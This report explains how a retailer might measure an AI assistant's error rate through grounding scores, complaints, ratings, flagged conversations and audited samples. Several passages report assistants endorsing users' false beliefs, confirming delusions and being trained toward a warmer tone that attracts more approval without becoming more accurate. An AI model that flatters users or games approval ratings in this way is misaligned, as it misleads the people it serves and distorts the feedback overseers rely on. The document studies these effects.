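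Grounding scores are a poor guide to truth in legal research tools, because a source can be genuine and still not apply. They are also a poor guide in general web search, because pages disagree, contain errors or exist to mislead, and because the model can often answer correctly without them. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) likewise treats the gap between correct answers and supporting citations as separate from factual correctness, and describes it as acute for long answers. For both kinds of system, a grounding score still measures how easily a reader could verify an answer, which is worth knowing even when the answer is true. However, links may also make people trust an answer more than they should.

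The shop can find out which description fits its assistant by having people check whether, say, 100 randomly chosen supported claims and 100 unsupported ones are true. If five of the supported claims and ten of the unsupported ones are false, the grounding score is a weak guide to errors, even if the judge assesses support accurately. If one supported claim and 60 unsupported ones are false, the score is a reasonable stand-in for truth until the policies, the search or the model changes.

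## What complaints from users reveal about the error rate

If a shop's AI system promises free delivery to the islands because the shop's delivery page is outdated, a grounding score can't catch the error, since the page supports the answer. The customer finds out when the shop charges her for postage. Her complaint would give the shop evidence that its own documents lack, but if she pays without complaining, the shop doesn't learn of the error. The number of complaints depends on how often customers report errors like this one and how often others complain about correct answers.

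### Feedback channels and how often people use them

A user who thinks an answer is wrong may press thumbs-down, file an error report, correct the assistant in the next message, ask the question again, or leave a bad review of the app. Most do none of these. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers at Google for nine weeks as they used a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 200 of 36,000 exchanges. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot, who can press and hold a message to add a heart, do so for about one message in a thousand.

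People comment on answers more often in the conversation itself. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each follow-up prompt, reasoning that a prompt often contains a reaction to the previous answer. The model labeled about 7 percent of all prompts negative and 1 percent positive. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, 3.9 percent of which contained feedback.

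| Feedback | Product | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Heart (praise only) | Meta AI | 0.1% of messages |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Google coding assistant | 0.6% of exchanges, 2% of conversations |
| Positive or negative follow-up prompt | Google coding assistant | About 8% of exchanges |
| Feedback typed into the chat | ChatGPT | 3.9% of conversations |

These rates have different denominators, and they also depend on how feedback is counted. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback more often in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They also annotated the LMSYS conversations more densely than an earlier study had. The shop can't assume its customers respond at any of the rates in the table.

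The balance of praise and complaint also depends on the feedback channel. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports that 76 percent of ratings in October 2024 and 73 percent in November were thumbs-up. In Google's follow-up prompts, negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Nam and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied users have to explain the problem to get a better answer, while satisfied users don't need to write anything. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people who rate answers are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may be unusual, so the share of Claude ratings that were thumbs-down, about a quarter, is not an error rate either.

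Sentiment is an uncertain sign of a complaint. The developers often pasted error messages into their prompts, and the model wrongly classified these as annoyance. The researchers fixed this by having another model separate the messages from the user's own words. Two of the researchers then labelled samples by hand and agreed with 85 percent of the model's negative labels but only 75 percent of its neutral ones. Since the model had labelled about three quarters of all prompts neutral, it may have missed feedback in nearly a fifth of prompts, more than twice as many as it found. That estimate rests on only 50 neutral prompts. As Nam and colleagues point out, even a perfect sentiment label would measure only what users thought of an answer. A user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a false one.

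Repeated questions are even harder to interpret. A customer who asks twice about returning a kettle may doubt the first answer, but she may also have lost that answer or bought a second kettle.

App reviews alone can't give an error rate, because they don't record how many answers the apps gave. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) started with 3 million reviews of 90 apps, used keywords to narrow them to about 20,000, and ranked those by how likely they seemed to report a hallucination. Two researchers read the 1,000 highest-ranked reviews and confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations, of which 38 percent described factual errors and 15 percent fabricated information. Others described nonsense, endless repetition or images of people with three hands.

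The paper divides the 350 reports by the 20,000 filtered reviews to get a prevalence of 1.75 percent. Nobody read the other 19,000 reviews, so this figure is a lower bound. It also doesn't measure the share of answers that were wrong, because a single review may cover months of use.

Error reports come closest to what the shop wants, since the customer says a fact is wrong. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, but its GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra system cards don't give the share of conversations that users flag.

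### From a wrong answer to a complaint

A wrong answer leads to a complaint only if the customer notices the error and then takes the trouble to report it. Let e be the true error rate, n the probability that a customer notices an error, and r the probability that she reports an error she has noticed. Customers also complain about correct answers, perhaps because they dislike a rule or misremember it, and f is the probability that a correct answer draws a complaint. Then

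complaint rate = e·n·r + (1 − e)·f.

This is the same calculation as for an automatic judge with a sensitivity of n × r and a specificity of 1 − f, except that customers' sensitivity is likely to be very low. In an invented example, 10 percent of the shop's answers are wrong. Customers notice 25 percent of the errors, report 5 percent of those they notice, and complain about 0.2 percent of correct answers.

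| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complaint** | 125 | 180 | 305 |
| **No complaint** | 9,875 | 89,820 | 99,695 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The shop receives 305 complaints, or 0.3 percent of answers, although 10 percent of answers are wrong. Only one correct answer in 500 draws a complaint, yet 59 percent of the complaints are about correct answers. (The formula ignores customers who complain about a wrong answer for some other reason, such as its tone. If they did so as often as customers with correct answers, they would add about 20 complaints.)

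If someone at the shop checks every complaint and confirms the 125 errors, the shop knows that at least 0.125 percent of its answers were wrong. The true error rate is 80 times as high.

Suppose the shop halves its assistant's error rate to 5 percent. Complaints about real errors fall from 125 to about 63, while complaints about correct answers rise from 180 to 190, because there are more correct answers to complain about. Total complaints fall only 17 percent, from 305 to about 253, and would still be 200 if the assistant made no errors.

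The drop from 305 complaints to 253 is also hard to distinguish from chance, since it is only a little over two standard errors. If the shop gave 10,000 answers a month instead of 100,000, it would expect about 30 complaints before the improvement and 25 after, a difference that could easily be luck. Checking 400 random answers from each period would show the improvement more clearly, at about 2.7 standard errors, than counting the complaints from all 100,000 answers in each.

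Rearranging the formula gives the error rate in terms of the complaint rate:

e = (complaint rate − f) ÷ (n·r − f).

With the right values, the estimated error rate is 10 percent. If the shop wrongly assumes that f is 0.1 percent, the estimate rises to 17.8 percent, and if it assumes 0.3 percent, the estimate falls to 0.5 percent. An error of one complaint per 1,000 correct answers is enough to make the estimate useless, and the shop can't measure f without finding out which answers were correct.

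If n × r is smaller than f, complaints fall as errors increase. Warranty questions might work this way. A customer may complain immediately if the system correctly tells her that her warranty has run out, while a customer it wrongly tells that her warranty covers limescale has no reason to complain until her kettle breaks down.

### What changes the number of complaints

Whether a customer notices an error depends partly on the topic and on how well she knows it. If the assistant gives her the wrong delivery date, she finds out within days, but she may never discover that its advice about descaling was wrong. If she finds out late, she may email the shop instead of returning to the chat, so her complaint ends up in a different system from the answer that caused it.

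Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of chatbots, 11 of whom regularly used them for complex tasks. Some said they skimmed answers when they were busy, and one described checking as "more of a gut check". Such habits lower n. Even users who saw that something was wrong often didn't explain it. Eight described prompting again, and others started a new chat, tried another model or fixed the problem themselves. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong, and four of the five less experienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback. The study is too small to show how common these habits are, but it suggests that expertise can both raise and lower the number of complaints, because experts may notice more errors but correct them without telling anyone.

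The interface also affects what people report. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which resembles ChatGPT but lets users comment on highlighted passages and helps them phrase objections. Twenty people completed one writing task with each system. Their feedback messages averaged 242 characters in ChatGPT and 585 in FeedbackGPT, and the share that specified what to change rose from 66 to 91 percent. The two systems' answers did not differ significantly in how often they had faults such as unverifiable claims, so the interface probably explains most of the change in feedback. With only 20 people, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference in faults.

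Feedback can be longer without being more frequent, so the experiment doesn't measure r. The participants also had to work with each system for at least 20 minutes, whereas the shop's customers can close the chat.

An operator can also change the feedback rate by changing the assistant's manner. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that refusals rarely got one, even when refusing was appropriate. They then trained a model to attract more hearts, and in a live test the rate rose by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The model's helpfulness score had fallen in tests before release. Han and colleagues studied praise rather than complaints, but a warmer or more apologetic assistant might also draw fewer complaints without being more accurate.

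The table below applies such changes to the earlier illustration. All of the numbers are invented.

| Change | e | n | r | f | Complaints per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 5% | 0.2% | 305 |
| A more prominent thumbs-down button | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.4% | 610 |
| More expert customers | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 430 |
| More questions whose answers are hard to check | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% | 230 |
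| More errors that are harder to notice | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% | 260 |

The first four rows have the same true error rate, but the highest number of complaints is more than two and a half times the lowest. In the last row the error rate doubles and complaints fall by 15 percent. That could happen if the shop switched to a model that wrote more convincing answers and made subtler mistakes.

*Who's in Charge?* treats changes in ratings over time as informative, even though the absolute level of the ratings is not. This is reasonable as long as the users, topics and interface stay much the same. The shop can partly account for changes in these by tracking complaints separately for each topic and recording every change to the interface. Before introducing a new thumbs-down button, it could show the new button to a random half of its customers and the old one to the rest. Both groups would get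 answers from the same model, so apart from chance, any difference in complaints would come from the button.

Complaints can still give an early warning. If the shop usually gets one complaint a week about delivery to the islands and then gets 20 in a day, something has probably gone wrong with those answers. Someone can read the 20 conversations and find the outdated page without knowing n, r or f.

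### Which complaints point to real faults

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined complaints people type into chats. They used a language model to search public English conversations for users who repeated or rephrased a request, corrected the assistant, said it was wrong without correcting it, or asked whether it was sure. A second model then judged whether acting on the feedback would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than pointing out a mistake.

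The second model classified 47.9 percent of the negative feedback as reporting a general fault in the answer, meaning one that applies to all users. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications, agreed with 86.1 percent, disagreed with 7.3 percent, and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest. The share of feedback that reported a false statement is probably smaller than 47.9 percent, because general faults also included missing information, faulty logic and safety problems.

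An operator can't calculate an error rate from that share because it describes only the answers that people complained about. It corresponds to the 125 out of 305 complaints in the illustration, and it would change if the assistant became more accurate or customers became more critical.

The researchers next tested whether feedback helps a model repair an answer. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the user's feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had dealt with the issue. The researchers also ran the test on 2,000 answers in which they had planted an error, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. For these, they wrote simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error.

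| Share of issues fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% |

The results for real conversations are weak evidence. When a person checked the judge's verdicts on 63 of these revisions, the kappa was only 0.24, not far above chance agreement. The judge also assessed whether a revision had addressed the feedback, which favored models that had seen the feedback and meant they could pass by making a change the user was wrong to request. The planted errors provide a better test because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For these errors, the kappa was 0.81, and feedback still raised the share fixed by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one.

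The models fixed more errors when the feedback was more specific. On a smaller set of planted errors, telling them that an answer was wrong raised the share they fixed by about 3 and 10 points, while pointing out the problem raised it by about 6 and 17 points. A thumbs-down is like telling a model that its answer was wrong, so the shop would learn more by asking customers what the problem was, though some would probably abandon the complaint if they had to explain it.

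Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions directly and choose the better one. In real conversations where, according to the earlier verdicts, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge chose that revision in only 34 percent of 215 cases for the larger model and 54 percent of 274 cases for the smaller one. An analysis of planted errors suggests that this happened because the models made more changes to style and fewer to content without feedback, and the judge seemed to favor the style changes.

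The 34 and 54 percent figures don't measure the judge's general accuracy, because the researchers selected cases that a model had failed to fix unaided, and these are likely to be hard for a judge as well. They also selected the cases using the same verdicts that had agreed so poorly with a human reviewer, so some of the supposed fixes may not have been real. On planted errors, where the verdicts were more reliable, the judge preferred the real fix in 55 percent of cases for the larger model and 81 percent for the smaller one.

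Even at 55 percent, the judge failed to choose the corrected answer in almost half of the larger model's hard cases. The shop therefore shouldn't dismiss a complaint just because its automatic judge flags no error. A person with access to the current rules should check the complaint, since the customer may have noticed something that the judge can't detect.

### Complaints as test cases

After users flag a conversation, an operator can give the same question to a new model and see whether it answers better. Flagged conversations contain many more errors than ordinary ones, so checkers find plenty of failures without reading thousands of correct answers.

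On OpenAI's set of flagged conversations, GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 23 percent for individual claims but only 3 percent for whole answers. If the 23 percent means that the share of correct claims was 1.23 times as large, at most 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims were correct and at least 19 percent were false. OpenAI had reported that 4.5 to 12.9 percent of claims were false for earlier models on ordinary ChatGPT traffic. If the 23 percent instead means that GPT-5.5 made 23 percent fewer false claims, we can't use it to calculate a minimum error rate for GPT-5.4.

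OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged an error, checking whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that give the model little time to reason. The company expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production.

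The second measure is easier to check, but it can miss a new mistake. Suppose a customer flagged an answer that gave her 60 days to return a kettle when the limit is 30. If a new model's answer is 45 days, it hasn't repeated the error, but it is still wrong.

Testing a new model on flagged conversations also makes it look better than it is. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. The flagged conversations are in the test set because the old model's answers were wrong, so a new model will answer some of the questions correctly by chance, even if it is no better.

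In the illustration below, customers ask the shop's assistant 10,000 questions, and it gets 10 percent of them wrong.

| Type of question | Questions | Chance of a wrong answer | Wrong answers | Flagged by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered wrongly | 500 | 100% | 500 | 50 |
| Sometimes answered wrongly | 2,500 | 20% | 500 | 50 |
| Never answered wrongly | 7,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | | 1,000 | 100 |

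All 100 flagged answers are wrong. If the shop asks the same model the same questions again, the model will get all 50 of the first type wrong but only about 10 of the 50 of the second type. The error rate on the test set drops from 100 to 60 percent although the model hasn't changed. A shop that compared a new model's answers with the flagged ones would mistake this drop for an improvement.

Running the old model again on the same questions removes this advantage, because both models then get a fresh attempt, but some bias remains. Suppose a second model also gets 10 percent of questions wrong, but its mistakes are spread evenly over all 10,000. It would get about 10 of the 100 flagged questions wrong, compared with 60 for the old model. It would look six times better, even though the two are equally accurate on the shop's traffic, because the test set concentrates on the old model's weaknesses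 and contains hardly any of the new model's.

To compare the models fairly, the operator must choose questions without looking at how either model answered them. The shop can draw a random sample of recent questions, have both models generate new answers and check both sets. In the example, each model would then get about 10 percent wrong. The shop can also include flagged conversations as a separate group in an audit sample, if it weights them by their share of live traffic.

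Comparing two models on questions where users flagged a third model's answers is fairer than using questions flagged under one of the two, but it still favours whichever model shares fewer weaknesses with the third. OpenAI's cards don't break down the flagged answers by the earlier model that produced them. If GPT-5.4 produced many of them, the comparison with GPT-5.5 was biased against GPT-5.4. The gains on flagged conversations are therefore evidence that newer models avoid many errors that users have complained about, but the error rate in ordinary traffic may have improved by much less.

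A set of flagged conversations also leaves out every error that nobody noticed. If a new model stopped giving wrong delivery dates but still gave wrong descaling advice, it could do very well on the shop's flagged questions despite making many other errors.

Some flagged answers will have been correct. Unless somebody checks each complaint before adding it to the test set, a new model may lose marks for repeating a correct answer that a customer disliked. With a confirmed set, the shop can check before each release that the assistant isn't repeating an earlier mistake, such as telling customers they have 60 days to return a kettle. This check works even if the set doesn't represent live traffic.

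## Whether users rate correct answers higher than false ones

Complaints come only from users who notice an error and take the trouble to report it. Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would reveal errors only if users rated false answers lower than correct ones. Testing whether they do requires a user rating and an independent truth label for the same answer, and few studies have both.

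### Ratings and truth labels for the same answers

Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, tested a tutoring system during the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. Each student typed in a solution to a problem, received feedback from GPT-4o, revised the solution, and received feedback again. The student then rated from 1 to 5 whether the feedback "appeared to be factually correct". The 38 students gave 64 ratings, averaging 4.4. The first author and a student assistant separately checked the feedback for mistakes in physics and mathematics, then agreed on a verdict. They found errors in 13 of the 64 pieces of feedback, ranging from slips in calculation to wrong physical concepts.

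Some students had rated feedback on several problems, so the researchers compared ratings only for the most popular problem. There, students gave the 27 correct pieces of feedback an average rating of 4.3 and the nine incorrect ones 4.0. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 28 percent of the time if ratings had nothing to do with correctness (p = 0.28).

The students may still have been able to tell correct feedback from incorrect. The averages and their spread imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.5 to 1.1 points for the difference in ratings, so students might tend to rate incorrect feedback half a point higher or correct feedback a full point higher. With groups of 27 and nine, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 1.1 points. It would have needed about 460 ratings to detect a difference of 0.3 points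 as reliably. Maus and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to find a real effect.

The students' written comments also suggest that they missed errors. Only two students mentioned an error, although others may have noticed errors without writing about them. One student rated the feedback 1 out of 5 because the system had rejected a correct solution that used unusual axes. That error was easy to notice because it contradicted work the student was sure of.

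Even if the 0.3-point difference is real, the average rating would hardly respond to the error rate. With e as the true error rate,

average rating = 4.3 − 0.3 × e.

If the error rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent, the average rating would fall from 4.27 to 4.24. An operator would need about 17,000 ratings before the change and 17,000 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. If users rated exchanges as often as Google's developers rated their coding assistant, that would take about three million exchanges in each period. A slight change in the assistant's manner could easily shift the average by more than 0.03 points in the meantime.

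*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) has more ratings but a less direct question. Its participants were 114 people whose partners had used phones, online accounts or trackers to spy on or harass them. They gave 570 ratings of answers from four chatbots, saying how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. Experts had separately assessed the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and those they considered imperfect.

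Only 22 of the answers were perfect, so this comparison is also weak. An "imperfect" answer could be accurate but leave out a safety warning, and a survivor might reasonably find perfect advice hard to follow. However, anyone without technical knowledge would have struggled to recognise some of the errors. In 21 cases the chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, for problems it doesn't solve, such as spyware already on the phone.

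Survivors' ratings of whole chatbots only partly matched the experts' assessments. Survivors had the least confidence in Ruth, a specialised chatbot, and experts found inaccuracies in 62 percent of its answers, the highest share of the four chatbots. But survivors were about as confident in Aimee, another specialised chatbot, as in GPT-4o, even though experts rated 74 percent of Aimee's answers unsafe, compared with 54 percent of GPT-4o's. An operator who chose between those two by user confidence would have missed the difference in safety.

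Participants in the experiment *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) distinguished true content from false. They rated the accuracy of genuine content and of content with minor or major hallucinations, and could like, dislike or share it.

| Content | Perceived accuracy | Share liked |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.99 | 71% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.21 | 52% |
| Major hallucination | 2.43 | 34% |

These differences are much larger than the one in the physics study, plausibly because the physics students had asked for help with problems they found difficult and couldn't easily check the answers. The size of the error also matters, since participants liked half of the minor hallucinations. The shop's costliest errors, such as saying 60 days instead of 30, may look minor to a customer who doesn't know the rule.

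Even with this favourable result, likes would be an insensitive measure of the error rate. Suppose the shop's customers behaved like these participants, and the shop counted every answer without a like as flagged. If 10 percent of answers were wrong, half with minor errors and half with major ones, 31.7 percent of answers would be flagged. If the error rate fell to 5 percent, 30.3 percent would still be flagged. Customers would like wrong answers less often than correct ones, but most of the flagged answers would be correct.

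Many ratings of general-purpose chatbots have little to do with facts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations, most of which involved recommendations, emotions, politics or morals, and found only 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those contained an error, and two users had chosen the option with the most mistakes. The check is too small to establish how often that happens, but it shows that users can prefer the least accurate answer.

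### Ease of use and errors in hospital summaries

A hospital study from August 2026 seems at first to show that users were satisfied with an AI tool that made frequent errors. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, which evaluated a tool that summarises patients' records in a seven-hospital system. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers used 30 summaries to develop an automatic hallucination detector and five to validate it, then ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 claims.

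The 12 percent is a share of claims, not of patients or summaries. A summary contained about 60 claims, so the detector flagged about seven in each on average. This rate is not corrected for the detector's errors. On the five validation summaries, the detector disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 claims, an agreement rate of 96.95 percent. If disagreements were equally common in the other summaries and all went in one direction, the rate according to physicians could be as low as about 9 percent or as high as about 15 percent. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger error.

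Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8 percent found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9 percent were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. An operator who asked only about ease of use would have missed those doubts. Clinicians rated the tool as a whole, so the survey can't show whether they would have rated accurate summaries higher than inaccurate ones. They may have been cautious because they had found errors, or because they check anything a computer writes about a patient as a rule.

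*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), a study from the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, compared errors in summaries of patients' hospital stays with what doctors did rather than what they said. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the pilot covered 100 admissions. Residents, who are doctors still in training, edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

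Many operators treat an unedited draft as a success. The AI drafts would have scored better on that measure here, although they contained more errors. The residents may have trusted polished text too readily, which was the explanation that worried the hospital. They may also have edited mainly for style, in which case a clumsy but accurate physician's draft would have needed more edits.

### Citations, length, tone and agreement

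Ratings can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes on a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and chose the answer they preferred. In seven weeks, the site recorded about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes. The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each system from its wins and losses. They added features of the answers to the model, so that

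log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (feature of A − feature of B).

A positive β means users tended to prefer the answer with more of that feature, after controlling for which systems wrote the two answers. The last column below converts each β into the chance that an answer wins if it has one more normalised unit of the feature than an otherwise evenly matched answer.

| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
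|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage in user preference as supporting ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many users seem to have taken the presence of a link as a sign of quality, since irrelevant citations should have done worse if users had opened the links and penalized bad ones. Adding claims with irrelevant citations would therefore lower an assistant's grounding score but might raise its user ratings.

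The evidence is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from only about 800 conversations, and a language model classified the citations by comparing each claim with the page cited for it. Longer answers can hold more citations of both kinds, so length or the extra information may explain some of the apparent effect. A controlled experiment would show users the same answer with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none.

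The preference for length was less than half as strong for factual lookups, which are closest to what the shop's customers ask. People also don't always want more text. In the study of abuse survivors, 71 comments described answers as overwhelming, and 41 of those were about Ruth, which began every reply with a standard preamble. One participant was responding to a 692-word answer. The shop can't assume that longer answers will raise its ratings, but a change in length will probably affect them.

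Tone can have a similar effect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a paper on how people come to accept language models' errors, says that expressions of certainty such as "I am sure" significantly increase users' trust, as do longer answers, even when they are less accurate. If an assistant sounded certain only when it was right, its tone would help users rate correct answers higher than false ones. But if the shop told its assistant to stop saying "I think" and "probably", correct and false answers alike would sound more certain, and ratings could improve without any answer becoming more accurate.

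Agreement with the user may be the most troublesome of these influences, because it can lead users to rate false answers higher than correct ones. *Who's in Charge?* used a classifier to find conversations in which Claude's replies could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or giving invented information. Among more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In a separate sample of unrated conversations, the risk came most often from sycophancy, in which the assistant endorsed what the user already believed, and less often from outright fabrication.

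Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the conversation showed that they had adopted a false belief, presumably without knowing it was false. The ratings apply to whole conversations, though, and people looking for confirmation may rate generously whatever the assistant tells them. The study couldn't compare their ratings with those they would have given a more accurate reply.

A customer of the shop might write, "I have 60 days to send this back, don't I?" The assistant will please her if it agrees, but may get a thumbs-down if it correctly says 30 days. If many conversations went this way, false answers would have a higher average rating than correct ones, and the assistant's ratings would improve as its error rate rose.

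### When ratings are more informative

A user who knows the subject can recognise a false answer at once. One person in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it hallucinated. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessing answers to scholarly questions often pointed out partly incorrect content unprompted. Typical examples had the general idea right but a value, parameter or technical term wrong. Tangential background in an answer could obscure the main error and make checking harder, even for experts.

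Expertise helps only if it covers the claim being rated. Competitors in a physics olympiad know more physics than most people their age, but the tutoring system was commenting on problems at the limit of their ability. Strong opinions can make ratings less accurate. Another user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. If the shop wants to give more weight to certain customers' ratings, it should choose them by how often their past ratings matched truth labels, not by how knowledgeable or confident they sound.

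Users can test some answers by acting on them. A programmer can run the code an assistant has written, and a traveller will find out at the hotel whether a booking exists. The error messages that Google's developers pasted into their prompts are better evidence of whether the code worked than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but they are incomplete because a program can run without an error message and still produce the wrong result.

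The timing of the rating also matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, the share of thumbs-up was well below average for conversations with evidence that users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that didn't fit their own values. Many of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and later returned to say they regretted it. Regret doesn't show that an answer was false, since an accurate answer can also lead to a decision someone regrets. Still, the contrast with users who had adopted false beliefs and remained content suggests that people rate differently once they have seen the consequences.

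The shop could ask for a second rating once the outcome is known. If the assistant tells a customer that her refund will arrive within a week, the shop can ask ten days later whether it did. This would catch wrong dates and charges, but not wrong advice about limescale. It would also miss errors that discourage people from acting. A customer wrongly told that she can't return her kettle will probably keep it and never discover the mistake.

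The wording of the question also affects ratings. The physics students rated the feedback 4.4 for correctness but only 3.6 for usefulness, and they most often criticized it for not adapting to their own approach to the problem. A single satisfaction rating would have combined the two. Asking directly about accuracy at least separates customers who doubt that the stated return period is correct from those who dislike it. But customers who don't know the right answer still can't reliably judge accuracy, as the students' high marks for faulty feedback show.

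A warning can make people more discerning. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a warning lowered the perceived accuracy of minor and major hallucinations without lowering that of genuine content, and it made participants dislike the hallucinations more. The same effect would be useful to the shop, but participants in an experiment probably read warnings more attentively than customers who see the same line under every answer.

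### Grounding and satisfaction in a deployed assistant

If users value well-supported answers, improving an assistant's grounding should raise its ratings. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from internal documents at Bloomberg, the financial information company. In a month-long pilot, 55 employees put about 4,000 questions to an ordinary RAG assistant. It sometimes invented web addresses or cited real documents that didn't contain the information.

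After searching for documents, the EvidenT system checks passages against their sources before it writes an answer. A language model first copies relevant passages from the documents. Ordinary code then compares the five-word sequences in each passage with those in the document it supposedly came from. If more than 70 percent match, the passage stays. If fewer match, the code keeps only the matching part. If none match, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the citation or drops the passage. The model writes its answer from the passages that remain. Users can click a citation to see the exact source text highlighted.

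The team tested this on about 500 questions from the pilot, using a smaller and a larger Llama model. They compared it with a version that simply told the model to cite its sources.

| Measure | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers citing at least one source that experts had chosen | 52% → 77% | 73% → 93% |
| Answers citing an address that the search had not returned | 31% → 0% | 18% → 0% |

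The paper calls the first measure groundedness and the second hallucination, but both concern citations. An answer could cite the right document and still misstate its contents, so a hallucination rate of zero by this measure doesn't mean the answers contained no false claims.

The company then deployed the system to more than 200 employees for five months. Thumbs-up feedback was 28 percent higher, in relative terms, than for the ordinary RAG assistant. For example, if 60 percent of the ordinary assistant's ratings had been positive, about 77 percent of the new system's would have been. Users' ratings of relevance improved by 19 percent over the period, and 90 percent of users kept using the assistant.

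Grounding and satisfaction therefore improved together, but the comparison covers only two versions. The team measured grounding on test questions from the pilot and satisfaction in live use, and it did not randomly assign employees to the old or new system. Kabra and colleagues say that the live figures shouldn't be read as isolated causal estimates, because search quality, the interface and the mix of users can all affect them. The highlighted passages alone might have pleased people by saving them time, much as a warmer tone may have led users to give Meta's chatbot more hearts.

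The study also has no labels for whether the live answers were true, so an answer that faithfully quoted an outdated manual could have counted as a success on both grounding and user satisfaction.

Votes in *Search Arena* provide somewhat better evidence that users prefer answers from a model with access to sources. *Search Arena* compared two versions of the same Gemini model on a general chat site, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations so that links couldn't influence the vote. Users showed no significant preference across all 544 comparisons, but on factual lookups they preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Miroyan and colleagues attribute this preference to the precise figures, dates and names in answers based on web pages. Such details are often a sign of better information, but a model can also invent them, and nobody checked whether the preferred answers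 were correct.

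## Correcting the measured rate with a human-checked sample

To estimate what share of its answers are wrong, the shop can have people check a random sample for truth and use the results to correct the rate at which an automatic judge flags the same answers. Customer feedback and the judge's flags are not enough on their own. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers in a month and the judge flags 12,000 of them, a raw rate of 12.0 percent. The shop then draws an audit sample of 500 answers, with the results below.

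| Audit sample | Wrong | Correct | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| **Judge does not flag** | 14 | 424 | 438 |
| **Total** | 52 | 448 | 500 |

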